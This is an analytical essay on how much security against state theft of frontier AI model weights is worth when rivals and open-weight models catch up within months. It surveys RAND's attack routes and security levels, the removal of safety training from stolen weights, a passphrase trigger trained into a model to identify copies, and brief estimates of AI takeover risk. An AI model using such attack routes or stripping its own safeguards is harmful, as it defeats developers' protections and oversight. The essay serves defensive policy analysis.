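# How much protecting AI model weights from states is worth when rivals soon reach similar capabilities

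## Model weights, state attackers and security levels

An AI model's weights are the numbers training produces, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Companies first guarded these files as trade secrets. Public safety became a second reason once developers began to expect models that could help people build weapons. Some developers held that a model able to advance a state's weapons programme needs security strong enough to stop another state from stealing it.

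People disagree about how much that security is worth, because capabilities also spread without theft. Rival companies catch up, often within months, and some of them release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A state may also have capable laboratories of its own. Stealing weights may therefore only give a state a capability some months earlier than it would otherwise have had it. Some people conclude that security strong enough to stop states achieves too little. Others think even a short lead is worth protecting, or that strong security is worthwhile only if all the leading developers adopt it.

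### What a thief gets

A developer begins with an architecture, the plan for how a model turns input into output through long chains of arithmetic. The weights are numbers used in that arithmetic, and they start out close to random. Training runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output is good. The finished weights are the product of all the money, data and ingenuity that went into the process, and they are stored in one file, which takes up terabytes for a leading model.

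Training a model costs far more than running it, and someone who steals the weights pays only to run it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, GPT-4's training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

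The thief also escapes the safeguards. Developers use software to screen requests and answers, keep records of who asks for what, and can close accounts. None of these safeguards are in the stolen file, so they don't apply to someone who runs a copy on their own machines. Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers train a model before release to refuse dangerous requests. But that training only adjusts the weights, and whoever holds them can adjust them again. Thiergart, in the talk *Security* (2025), considered the loss of safeguards much worse than the loss of intellectual property. The developer also cannot recall or patch a stolen copy.

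To run a stolen model, the thief needs chips and the architecture as well as the weights, though RAND notes that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. To build the next model, the thief would also need the training data, the staff, far more computing power, and what people in the field call algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work well. Those secrets are a separate target and in one respect harder to defend. A file of several terabytes is slow and conspicuous to move, whereas an algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart observed, and an engineer can memorize it. The thief can train the stolen weights further or use the model's output to train its own, but the stolen file does not include the developer's later improvements.

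A shortage of computing power limits some uses of a stolen model more than others. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to one, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A weapons programme does not need to make a profit, and it has perhaps a few hundred specialists to serve rather than the millions of users of a commercial service. It could therefore get all the access it wanted even if the state had too few chips to run such a service.

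### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of the subject uses vocabulary from RAND, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They collected 38 distinct ways to get at a model's weights and sorted them into nine groups. Many are ordinary hacking methods, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, or finding a forgotten and less protected copy. Attackers can also tamper with a supplier's product, read data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions, bribe or blackmail an employee, get their own candidate hired, or break in with weapons. The list also includes distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation copies a model's behaviour without taking its weights, so in a discussion of head starts it belongs with the ways capabilities spread without theft.

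The experts then judged how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, called operational capacity classes OC1 to OC5. By their estimates, eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4, OC5 or both. Each class has a matching security level, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Who they are | Some of what the level adds |
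|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority work | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through a restricted interface; two independent layers of security |
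| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top states can run over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that such states care about most | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

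The hardware limit at SL4 exploits the size of the weights file. At a maximum of one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes over eleven days to leave the device, during which someone may notice. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought it was ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

No single measure is enough to reach a security level, because attackers can get to the same file by several independent methods. Even flawless software would not stop them from bribing an engineer. This favours attackers, especially states, which can try many methods at once with tools they already have. An OC5 operation is defined as one with about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion and using infrastructure and access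 that the state has built up over decades. Such operations are rare even for the strongest states, but smaller ones are common. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its cyber forces.

The upper levels are less well supported than the lower ones, because the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. A year later Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force that aims to make it achievable, guessed informally that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on SL4.

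### What "state-proof" means

The security levels allow for some successful attacks. An SL4 system can "likely" thwart most standard operations, and an SL5 system could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority ones. Under a definition from online discussion among AI safety researchers, security is "state-proof" if China would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to get the weights within two years, even if the attempt ranked among its three most important cyberattacks of the year. This standard corresponds roughly to SL5, and some security practitioners doubt that anyone could meet it for a file in daily use.

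The two-year period matters as much as the percentage. If the risk is the same every month, a 10 to 20% chance of theft over two years means a chance of about 3 to 5% over six months, 5 to 11% over one year and 19 to 36% over four years. Real operations need time to prepare, so the risk is probably lower than this in the early months and higher in the later ones.

How long security has to protect a model's weights depends on how soon rivals catch up. If others will match the model six months after it appears, a theft in the eighteenth month gives the thief nothing it could not have had anyway, so the security has to hold for only six months. A short lag therefore makes protection both easier and less valuable.

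The lag may also affect how hard a state tries to steal the weights, because it changes what they are worth to that state. SL4 should hold against a state that treats the developer as one target among a hundred, and SL5 against a state that makes it a top priority. If a state's own laboratories will have the same capability within months, stealing the weights is a poor use of one of its few top-priority operations, although a state that is unsure of its laboratories or in a hurry might decide otherwise.

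### Thresholds for help to a state weapons programme

Developers have published frontier safety frameworks that tie these levels of protection to what a model can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary. Many of the frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a model must have stronger safeguards.

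The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Many more people could then do great harm. For models at this level, the policy called for security against theft by non-state attackers. The upper threshold, CBRN-4, concerns help to people who are already experts. The policy defined it as "the ability to substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". Its examples were designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes and dramatically lowering technical barriers.

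Anthropic expected to require the next standard up, AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), for CBRN-4. The ASL-4 security standard would protect weights against theft by states. It was also the minimum for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. The company has since revised the policy.

A terrorist cell gains little from a model whose special value lies in helping teams of weapons scientists, because it has no such team. States have these teams, and they also run the operations that SL3 security would not stop. A developer that keeps out criminals but not intelligence services therefore leaves its weights exposed to the actors that gain from the capability the threshold covers. Refusals and account checks are no substitute, because neither applies once the weights are stolen.

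However, the definition covers moderately resourced programmes, while SL5 is a defence against the most capable cyber powers, and these may be different countries. A great power with a large nuclear arsenal and decades of weapons research may have less to gain from the model than a smaller state, but the smaller state may be unable to mount an OC5 operation. North Korea fits both descriptions better than most states because it has weapons programmes and a large hacking force. Otherwise, the danger depends on a strong state stealing the weights and then passing them on or losing them. If the worry is mainly about moderately resourced states, SL4 might cover much of it.

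### The public record of thefts

As of early December 2026, no government, company or news organisation appears to have confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably. The first was a language model from Meta that appeared online in March 2023. The second was from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both models became available to everyone, whereas a state that stole weights for a weapons programme would want to keep them to itself.

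The closest thing to a weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers and suffered two break-ins in October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the first exposed customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. Investigators traced that attack to a well-known criminal group that was after money, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. This is the kind of attacker SL3 should stop. The second break-in came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's machines, which is one of the supply-chain routes on RAND's list. The case is weak evidence about state attackers, but it shows that firms other than the developer that trained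 a model can hold its weights.

Official accusations against China have concerned a different method, distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of drawing billions of tokens out of American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe this as the core of the firms' development strategy. Distillation requires accounts and proxies but no break-in at a data centre. AI developers have also faced espionage. Thiergart recalled an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

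The lack of known thefts of model weights by states is weak evidence of safety, because several could have happened without becoming known. A state that stole weights for its weapons scientists would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and it could run the model on its own machines, where the developer would not see its requests. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Most intruders in such operations go undiscovered for years.

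A confirmed theft would show that a state could get the weights and thought them worth the trouble, but not how much sooner its weapons programme reached its goal than it would have with the next open-weight release, a distilled copy or a model from its own laboratories. The value of security depends on that difference too. RAND observes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies no longer has any value. The same reasoning applies, less completely, to a closed model that others are about to equal. If the state would have reached the same capability some months later anyway, preventing the theft would have delayed it only by those months.

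## The view that state-proof security buys too little

There are four arguments that, because the delay is so short, the money and effort spent on keeping states out should go elsewhere. Two of them depend on the cost of inference (running a trained model) or on what a state can get without theft.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Anyone can download open-weight models. The best of them are a few months behind the closed ones. | Stolen weights add only what those months are worth. |
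| Inference cost | Users increasingly buy better answers by spending more computing power each time a model runs. A thief has to pay for that too. | The weights alone are worth less than they used to be. |
| Resilience | Controls can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Some defences work no matter who has it. | Those defences should come first. |
| Futility | The strongest states can get into any system in daily use. Trying to stop them slows research. | The attempt costs more than it achieves. |

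Few people hold all four, though Saxe (2026) comes fairly close in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He writes that open-weight models are only a few months behind, that attackers can remove their safety training and then train them further for attack, and that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes. But he is arguing against limits on who may use AI for cybersecurity work, not about how well developers should guard their weights. Much of the case for this view comes from writers who, like him, were addressing a related question, and some of them want weights protected.

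### Substitution by open-weight models

In a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee listed the reasons an attacker might have for stealing weights and found several of them weak. A thief would have poor prospects of selling public access, and would learn little about how to build the next model unless the developer had trained the stolen one on its own internal documents. In that case, the thief could get the secrets out by asking the model. Another state might pay over $100 million for a copy, but Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if open-weight models are a couple of months behind. Hacktivists might publish stolen weights out of conviction, but a state probably would not, because the theft would damage its diplomatic relations once the developer recognised the model. The developer could do so, for instance, by typing in a secret passphrase that it had trained the model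 to react to.

A state seems to have a stronger motive to steal a model if it wants to strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, or if the developer has not yet released the model.

The availability of substitutes is a good reply to the worry that states will steal models for weapons work. A weapons programme can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a stolen model's only advantage is its greater ability. For cyber skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measures that advantage in months. A state's own firms can also copy closed models through distillation. The six Chinese firms that American agencies accused of doing this in September drew on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). How far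 distillation can take them is less clear. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, thinks people sometimes overstate it, pointing out that even if the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly from the outputs of OpenAI's o1, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests.

The argument also assumes that an open-weight model that is a few months behind in general is also a few months behind at the particular job, which may be false for weapons science. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which discusses an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, predicts that open-weight models will stay fairly close in coding because so much code is public, but that this is less likely in fields such as medicine and law, where less of the necessary data is public. Weapons science is probably more like medicine than coding, since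 much of the useful knowledge is secret or known only to people who have done the work. If so, lags measured on coding and hacking understate what a weapons programme would gain from stealing the weights.

The larger gap in the argument is that it overlooks unreleased models. It usually compares an open-weight model with a closed one that the public can already use, but a developer may run a better model internally for some time before release. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing such a model if it speeds up AI research. In his example, a future OpenAI model makes research five times as fast, and a country that steals it gets the same boost. At that rate, six months with the model would yield two and a half years of research, so a lead measured in months would understate the loss. Banerjee thinks the theft may not be worth much without such a boost.

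This might also explain why *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the stakes much higher, warning that adversaries who steal weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". That is hard to reconcile with a lag of a few months, unless the stolen model also speeds up the thief's own research or the thief was much further behind than the average follower.

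### The cost of running a stolen model

Developers can improve a model's answers by spending more on training, which produces better weights. They can also let the model work longer on each question, which leaves the weights unchanged but adds to the cost of every answer. OpenAI demonstrated the second method in 2024 with o1, whose score on a difficult mathematics test rose with the computing power it used per question.

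Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that the shift toward spending more compute on inference makes weights less worth stealing. He uses a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much training. If training stays at GPT-4's level while inference per task grows a hundredfold, the model performs like one with about 25 times GPT-4's training. A thief who takes the weights gets only the benefit of the GPT-4-level training and has to pay for the extra inference on every task. Ord also cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year, so after two years the theft would save only a sixteenth as much.

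The conclusion depends on training compute levelling off, which Ord presents as a scenario, not a forecast. For much of 2025 it looked plausible. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointing when OpenAI released it that February. Each GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last, but GPT-5 then broke this pattern. Continuing it would have taken about 10^27 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) before any fine-tuning.

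Training compute kept growing, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these trends, finds that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Claude Mythos 5, and expects about 15 times that by 2028. These are outsiders' estimates, but growth in model size is consistent with them. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, notes that Mythos is larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus and Sonnet models and credits the company with working out how to train a model of that size usefully. A thief who took such a model's weights would get the result of far more training compute than GPT-4 used.

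Inference has grown as well, so part of Ord's scenario has happened. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much in a year as its raw computing capacity. Developers have been able to fund both kinds of spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

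Ord also considers what happens if developers use the extra inference during training. A model works at length on hard problems, and the developer trains the next model to reach the same answers directly. DeepMind trained its Go-playing program, AlphaGo Zero, this way. With a search through possible moves, the finished system had an estimated rating of 5,185, far above any human. Without the search it still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional, although it had begun with no knowledge of the game. Much of what the search discovered had ended up in the weights. Ord calls the overall effects of this case ambiguous, but it seems fairly clear that the more inference a developer uses this way, the more capability a stolen weights file contains.

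Even where Ord's assumption holds, inference costs bear lightly on a small user. His argument concerns a thief who wants to run the model at something like the scale of the leading services, and the figures in his appendix show how much scale matters. Ignoring later fine-tuning, he puts a model's total computing cost at roughly

ND + dNI

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens per answer. Running the model costs more than training it once dI is larger than D. With his rough values for a GPT-4-level model, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, that takes 10 billion questions.

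A weapons programme with 300 specialists who each ask 100 questions a day would ask about 11 million questions a year. Even if every answer were a hundred times longer than Ord's value, a year's use would come to about 1.1 × 10^12 tokens, or 11% of the training cost that the programme avoided. A year's use would cost as much as the training only if the answers were roughly a thousand times longer than Ord's value. Agents that work on one task for hours could reach that level, but the programme would then get a great deal of work for its money.

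Running an advanced AI model costs little by a state's standards. Interconnects guesses that serving a model of Mythos's size would take on the order of 100 high-end Nvidia chips and $10,000 a day, which is under $4 million a year. That cost would stop most individuals who downloaded such a model, but not a government. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for October, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for November, describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

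Ord's argument is stronger where substitution is weakest. To speed up a whole country's AI research with a stolen, unreleased model, a state would have to run many copies at once, on chips that its laboratories also want for experiments. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese laboratory with the same weights as an American one would therefore get less research out of them. How much less depends on how many chips it would divert from other work.

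### Resilience and the adaptation buffer

Some writers accept that AI will make terrible attacks easier but think that controlling who has the models is the wrong main defence. Toner argues this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the very best model costs more every year, so a policy aimed at the frontier requires watching only a few enormous computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls, and a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A policy meant to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, out of the wrong hands therefore requires watching more people every year and becomes less effective over time. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion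 because of the traces in the soil.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply. They proposed complementing such limits with adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a given amount of spread. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, argue that adversaries, especially states, can match the frontier within months, because the core techniques are well known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. If controls can delay adversaries by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when that time is up. Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could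 defeat it.

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all see some value in a delay of months. Toner calls the gap between the frontier and widely available models an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could, for example, help power companies rework their security, stockpile protective equipment, or develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner wants to lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and limited efforts to delay the spread. She includes preventing China from stealing American frontier models among the measures that are not so different from her own view. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that modest controls, done well, could give defenders time.

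On this account, a theft takes away time to prepare, at least against the thief, so the value of security depends on whether anyone uses that time. One test came in cybersecurity in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before others had similar models, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. By late October, people were talking of "Black October" after a wave of critical software flaws came to light. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that security teams were strained but that more people and money were going into repairs, which looked to him like the system working.

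The buffer seems to have been useful but too short. GLM 5.3 worked out its Firefox attacks from fixes that existed but had not yet reached users, so a few more months would have helped in those cases. Toner herself expects trouble if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, because each buffer might then be too short for the defensive work needed.

Resilience also protects less well against states than against terrorists, whom Toner mostly has in mind. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. A terrorist may have to order the DNA, but a state can make it in its own laboratories. States already have the specialists and materials that other controls try to keep from amateurs. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring help against a biological attack by anyone, but they do nothing against a better nuclear warhead.

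Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest objections to controls concern liberty. They fear licences for new models, bans on open-weight releases and limits on what researchers may publish. A developer that secures its own weights imposes none of these restrictions on the public, so the liberty objection mostly doesn't apply to weight security, though the expense still counts against it. Money saved on security also doesn't automatically go to resilience. Developers pay for data-centre security, while governments pay for most vaccine stockpiles. The two compete directly for resources only if the government pays for both or if developers' security staff would otherwise work on defences for everyone.

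### Futility

Brundage coined the term "security doomer", half in jest, for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He rejects the position but considers it reasonable and sets out the case for it. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the American government's personnel office. Iran heavily guarded its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but the United States and Israel sabotaged it in an operation that reportedly cost around a billion dollars. AI companies are in some ways harder to defend, because they depend on many suppliers, their systems change all the time, and their staff move between rivals. Requiring security clearances would shut out many of the foreign researchers they rely on. Brundage also estimates that no company leads its closest competitor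 by more than a few months, so one that halved its research speed to improve security could lose the lead it was trying to protect.

In reply, Brundage proposes giving up on most algorithmic secrets and concentrating on the weights. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the weights, because staff and customers can use the model through an interface. Engineers could therefore build data centres that let questions and answers through but not the weights. He cites as a precedent the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, which routinely keep their most valuable cryptographic keys from thieves even though billions of people depend on those keys every day.

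The comparison is only partly reassuring. Such a key is tiny, and its owner can keep it offline in a vault and rarely take it out, but a model's weights have to sit in the memory of many chips that run around the clock to answer questions. Brundage concedes that the hardware features meant to protect weights in use could not yet handle full-size models when he wrote. *AI Security Priorities* still counts protection against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

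But the futility argument is weaker than it appears, because it tends to leave out when states will get in. A theft that succeeds only after rivals have caught up gains the thief almost nothing. Brundage's own standard for success is that stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it, which is easier to achieve when rivals are close behind. Saxe's remark that a skilled team can penetrate any organisation may well be true of company networks, but the team still has to get the weights out unnoticed.

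The argument that states will get the weights regardless also fits badly with the argument that open-weight models are a good substitute. If open-weight models make stolen weights nearly worthless, a state has little reason to try hard for them, and security short of state-proof might be enough to keep it out. A state willing to spend whatever it takes presumably expects to gain more from the weights than from models it could download. Someone can hold both views by assuming that states misjudge what the weights are worth, or that they can steal them so easily that even a small gain justifies the effort. The case against strong security is weaker if it depends on one of those assumptions.

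A dispute over cryptography in December 2026 raised a similar question about whether discoveries can be contained. AI companies had privately told the American government of discoveries that affected some encryption systems in use, and officials called for government and industry to coordinate more closely. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, answered that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. She argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's growth.

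Goldwasser's argument is strong when applied to ideas. Two laboratories can make the same discovery independently, and a single sentence may be enough to pass it on. Weights are different. Other laboratories can build a model that does the same things, but they won't arrive at the same file by chance, and the file is slow to copy out. Her argument therefore supports substitution and resilience better than futility. It also allows for delay. She considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if people need time to assess it and protect those systems, and she objects only to slowing the research itself.

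## The view that even a short lead is worth protecting

Brundage would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and guard the weights, which few people need to access. An idea about training helps only when someone uses it to make better weights, which takes many chips, and governments have some control over who gets the chips. A developer that keeps its weights secure can therefore lose many ideas and still stay ahead, at least of a rival that is short of chips.

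In Brundage's rough design, weights would leave the data centre only if several people approved the transfer. Equipment at both ends of every cable would let through known kinds of questions and answers, up to a daily limit, and anything else would trigger a review. Armed guards would protect the building, and well-funded testers would keep trying to break in. A company could apply these measures to its most sensitive models and run the others more conveniently. His precedent is nuclear weapons, which their owners have spent billions of dollars keeping both safe from thieves and ready for use. Anyone who wants a bomb still does better to build one than to steal one. This comparison has the same weakness as his comparison with cryptographic keys, since a warhead can sit idle for decades.

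Part of Brundage's case holds however short today's lead is. He thinks some weights will always be worth guarding well, such as those of a model that cost billions of dollars to train, learned from very sensitive data or does very sensitive work. Security that can withstand states takes years to develop, so the work has to start before the model that needs it exists. This is a good reason to develop such security, but a weaker reason to apply it to every leading model now.

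Specialists seem to agree that protecting AI systems from states matters. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance. Hardware that protects weights while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-proof module to hold them came eighth. But they also ranked projects by value for money, and none of the top six was hardware for protecting weights. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers.

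Brundage's case also requires distillation to be a worse way of getting a model than theft. In 2025 he thought it was, and that a thief would sometimes need the original, for instance when a lot depended on the underlying model before fine-tuning. Followers have come closer since then. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement Anthropic published that month in response to the resulting debate, its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but not level with them. If he is right, the original is still worth stealing, but only for the few months of progress the thief would gain.

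### Using the months to warn and prepare

A leader can use its lead to reduce the danger before others catch up. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. He says this gap has held for several years and expects it to last. His main worry is superhuman AI that acts against people. If the closed models are safe and the open-weight ones are dangerous, he argues, the closed models will have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. Even after that, he expects the defenders to have the advantage.

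Alexander is writing about published weights and is neutral on whether anyone should restrict them, but his reasoning also applies to theft. A thief can retrain a safe model into a dangerous one, which shortens the six months of warning to the time retraining takes.

He is less hopeful that governments would use the warning. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but overreacts after a small one. So he is fairly relaxed about terrorists. He expects AI to make their attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and he thinks the first few deaths would bring a crackdown. He admits that AI might improve so fast, and attacks might be so rare, that no small attack comes before a much deadlier one.

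A state weapons programme is a harder case for this theory because it may work in secret for years without causing a small disaster that the public could react to. Warning would have to come from the developer's own capability tests, and governments would have to act on the test results alone, which Alexander thinks they are bad at.

Some defences also take much longer than six months to build. In a July statement, Amodei warns that capable models might soon help people turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly, using widely available materials, while defence would take several years at best. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Suppose a defence takes three years and rivals are six months behind. Rivals would have the capability for 30 months before the defence is ready if the weights stay safe, while a state that stole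 them on the first day would have it for 36. Protecting the lead therefore removes one-sixth of the exposure, which helps but leaves most of the problem. A few months matter more where defenders can work fast, as they can when fixing software flaws.

### Using the months to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers use time differently, by improving their models more slowly and spending the time they gain on making them safe. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By September 2026, he considered current models an almost endless source of such lessons. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants the United States to keep its lead, so the size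 of that lead limits how much the country can slow down unless China slows down too.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, gives illustrative numbers. At full speed, AI might take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance that it takes over irreversibly. Limiting how much risk each company may run could cut that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty. If the numbers are even roughly right, though, the best reason to protect a lead is that a country without one would find it much harder to slow down, which has little to do with foreign weapons programmes.

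The AI Futures Project points out that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. When security is poor, the group sees a case for spending more of the extra time at lower levels of capability. A slowdown can therefore still be worthwhile when security is weak, though the best time for it may change.

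Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This kind of slowdown would make security more important, because the finished model would sit on the company's servers during the wait. A thief would not be bound by the law and could start using the model for this purpose at once.

A company may well not use its lead this way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning that race. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering, and concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. A company that uses its lead to win customers and raise money for larger models may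 end up with a longer lead but no more safety, in which case protecting its weights mostly protects its business.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If rivals kept going, six weeks would use up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. The 14-day wait is still far short of what Amodei wants the law to require.

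In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges the conflict Karpf describes. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This objection matters here because time for safety research is worth little if the research fails.

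The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. If only the leader slows down, the next company overtakes it, and the industry as a whole slows only a little.

### Staying ahead of China

In his July statement, Amodei says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. He ranks misuse by other kinds of attackers second. He thinks it doesn't matter whether an authoritarian government publishes its models' weights, because the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

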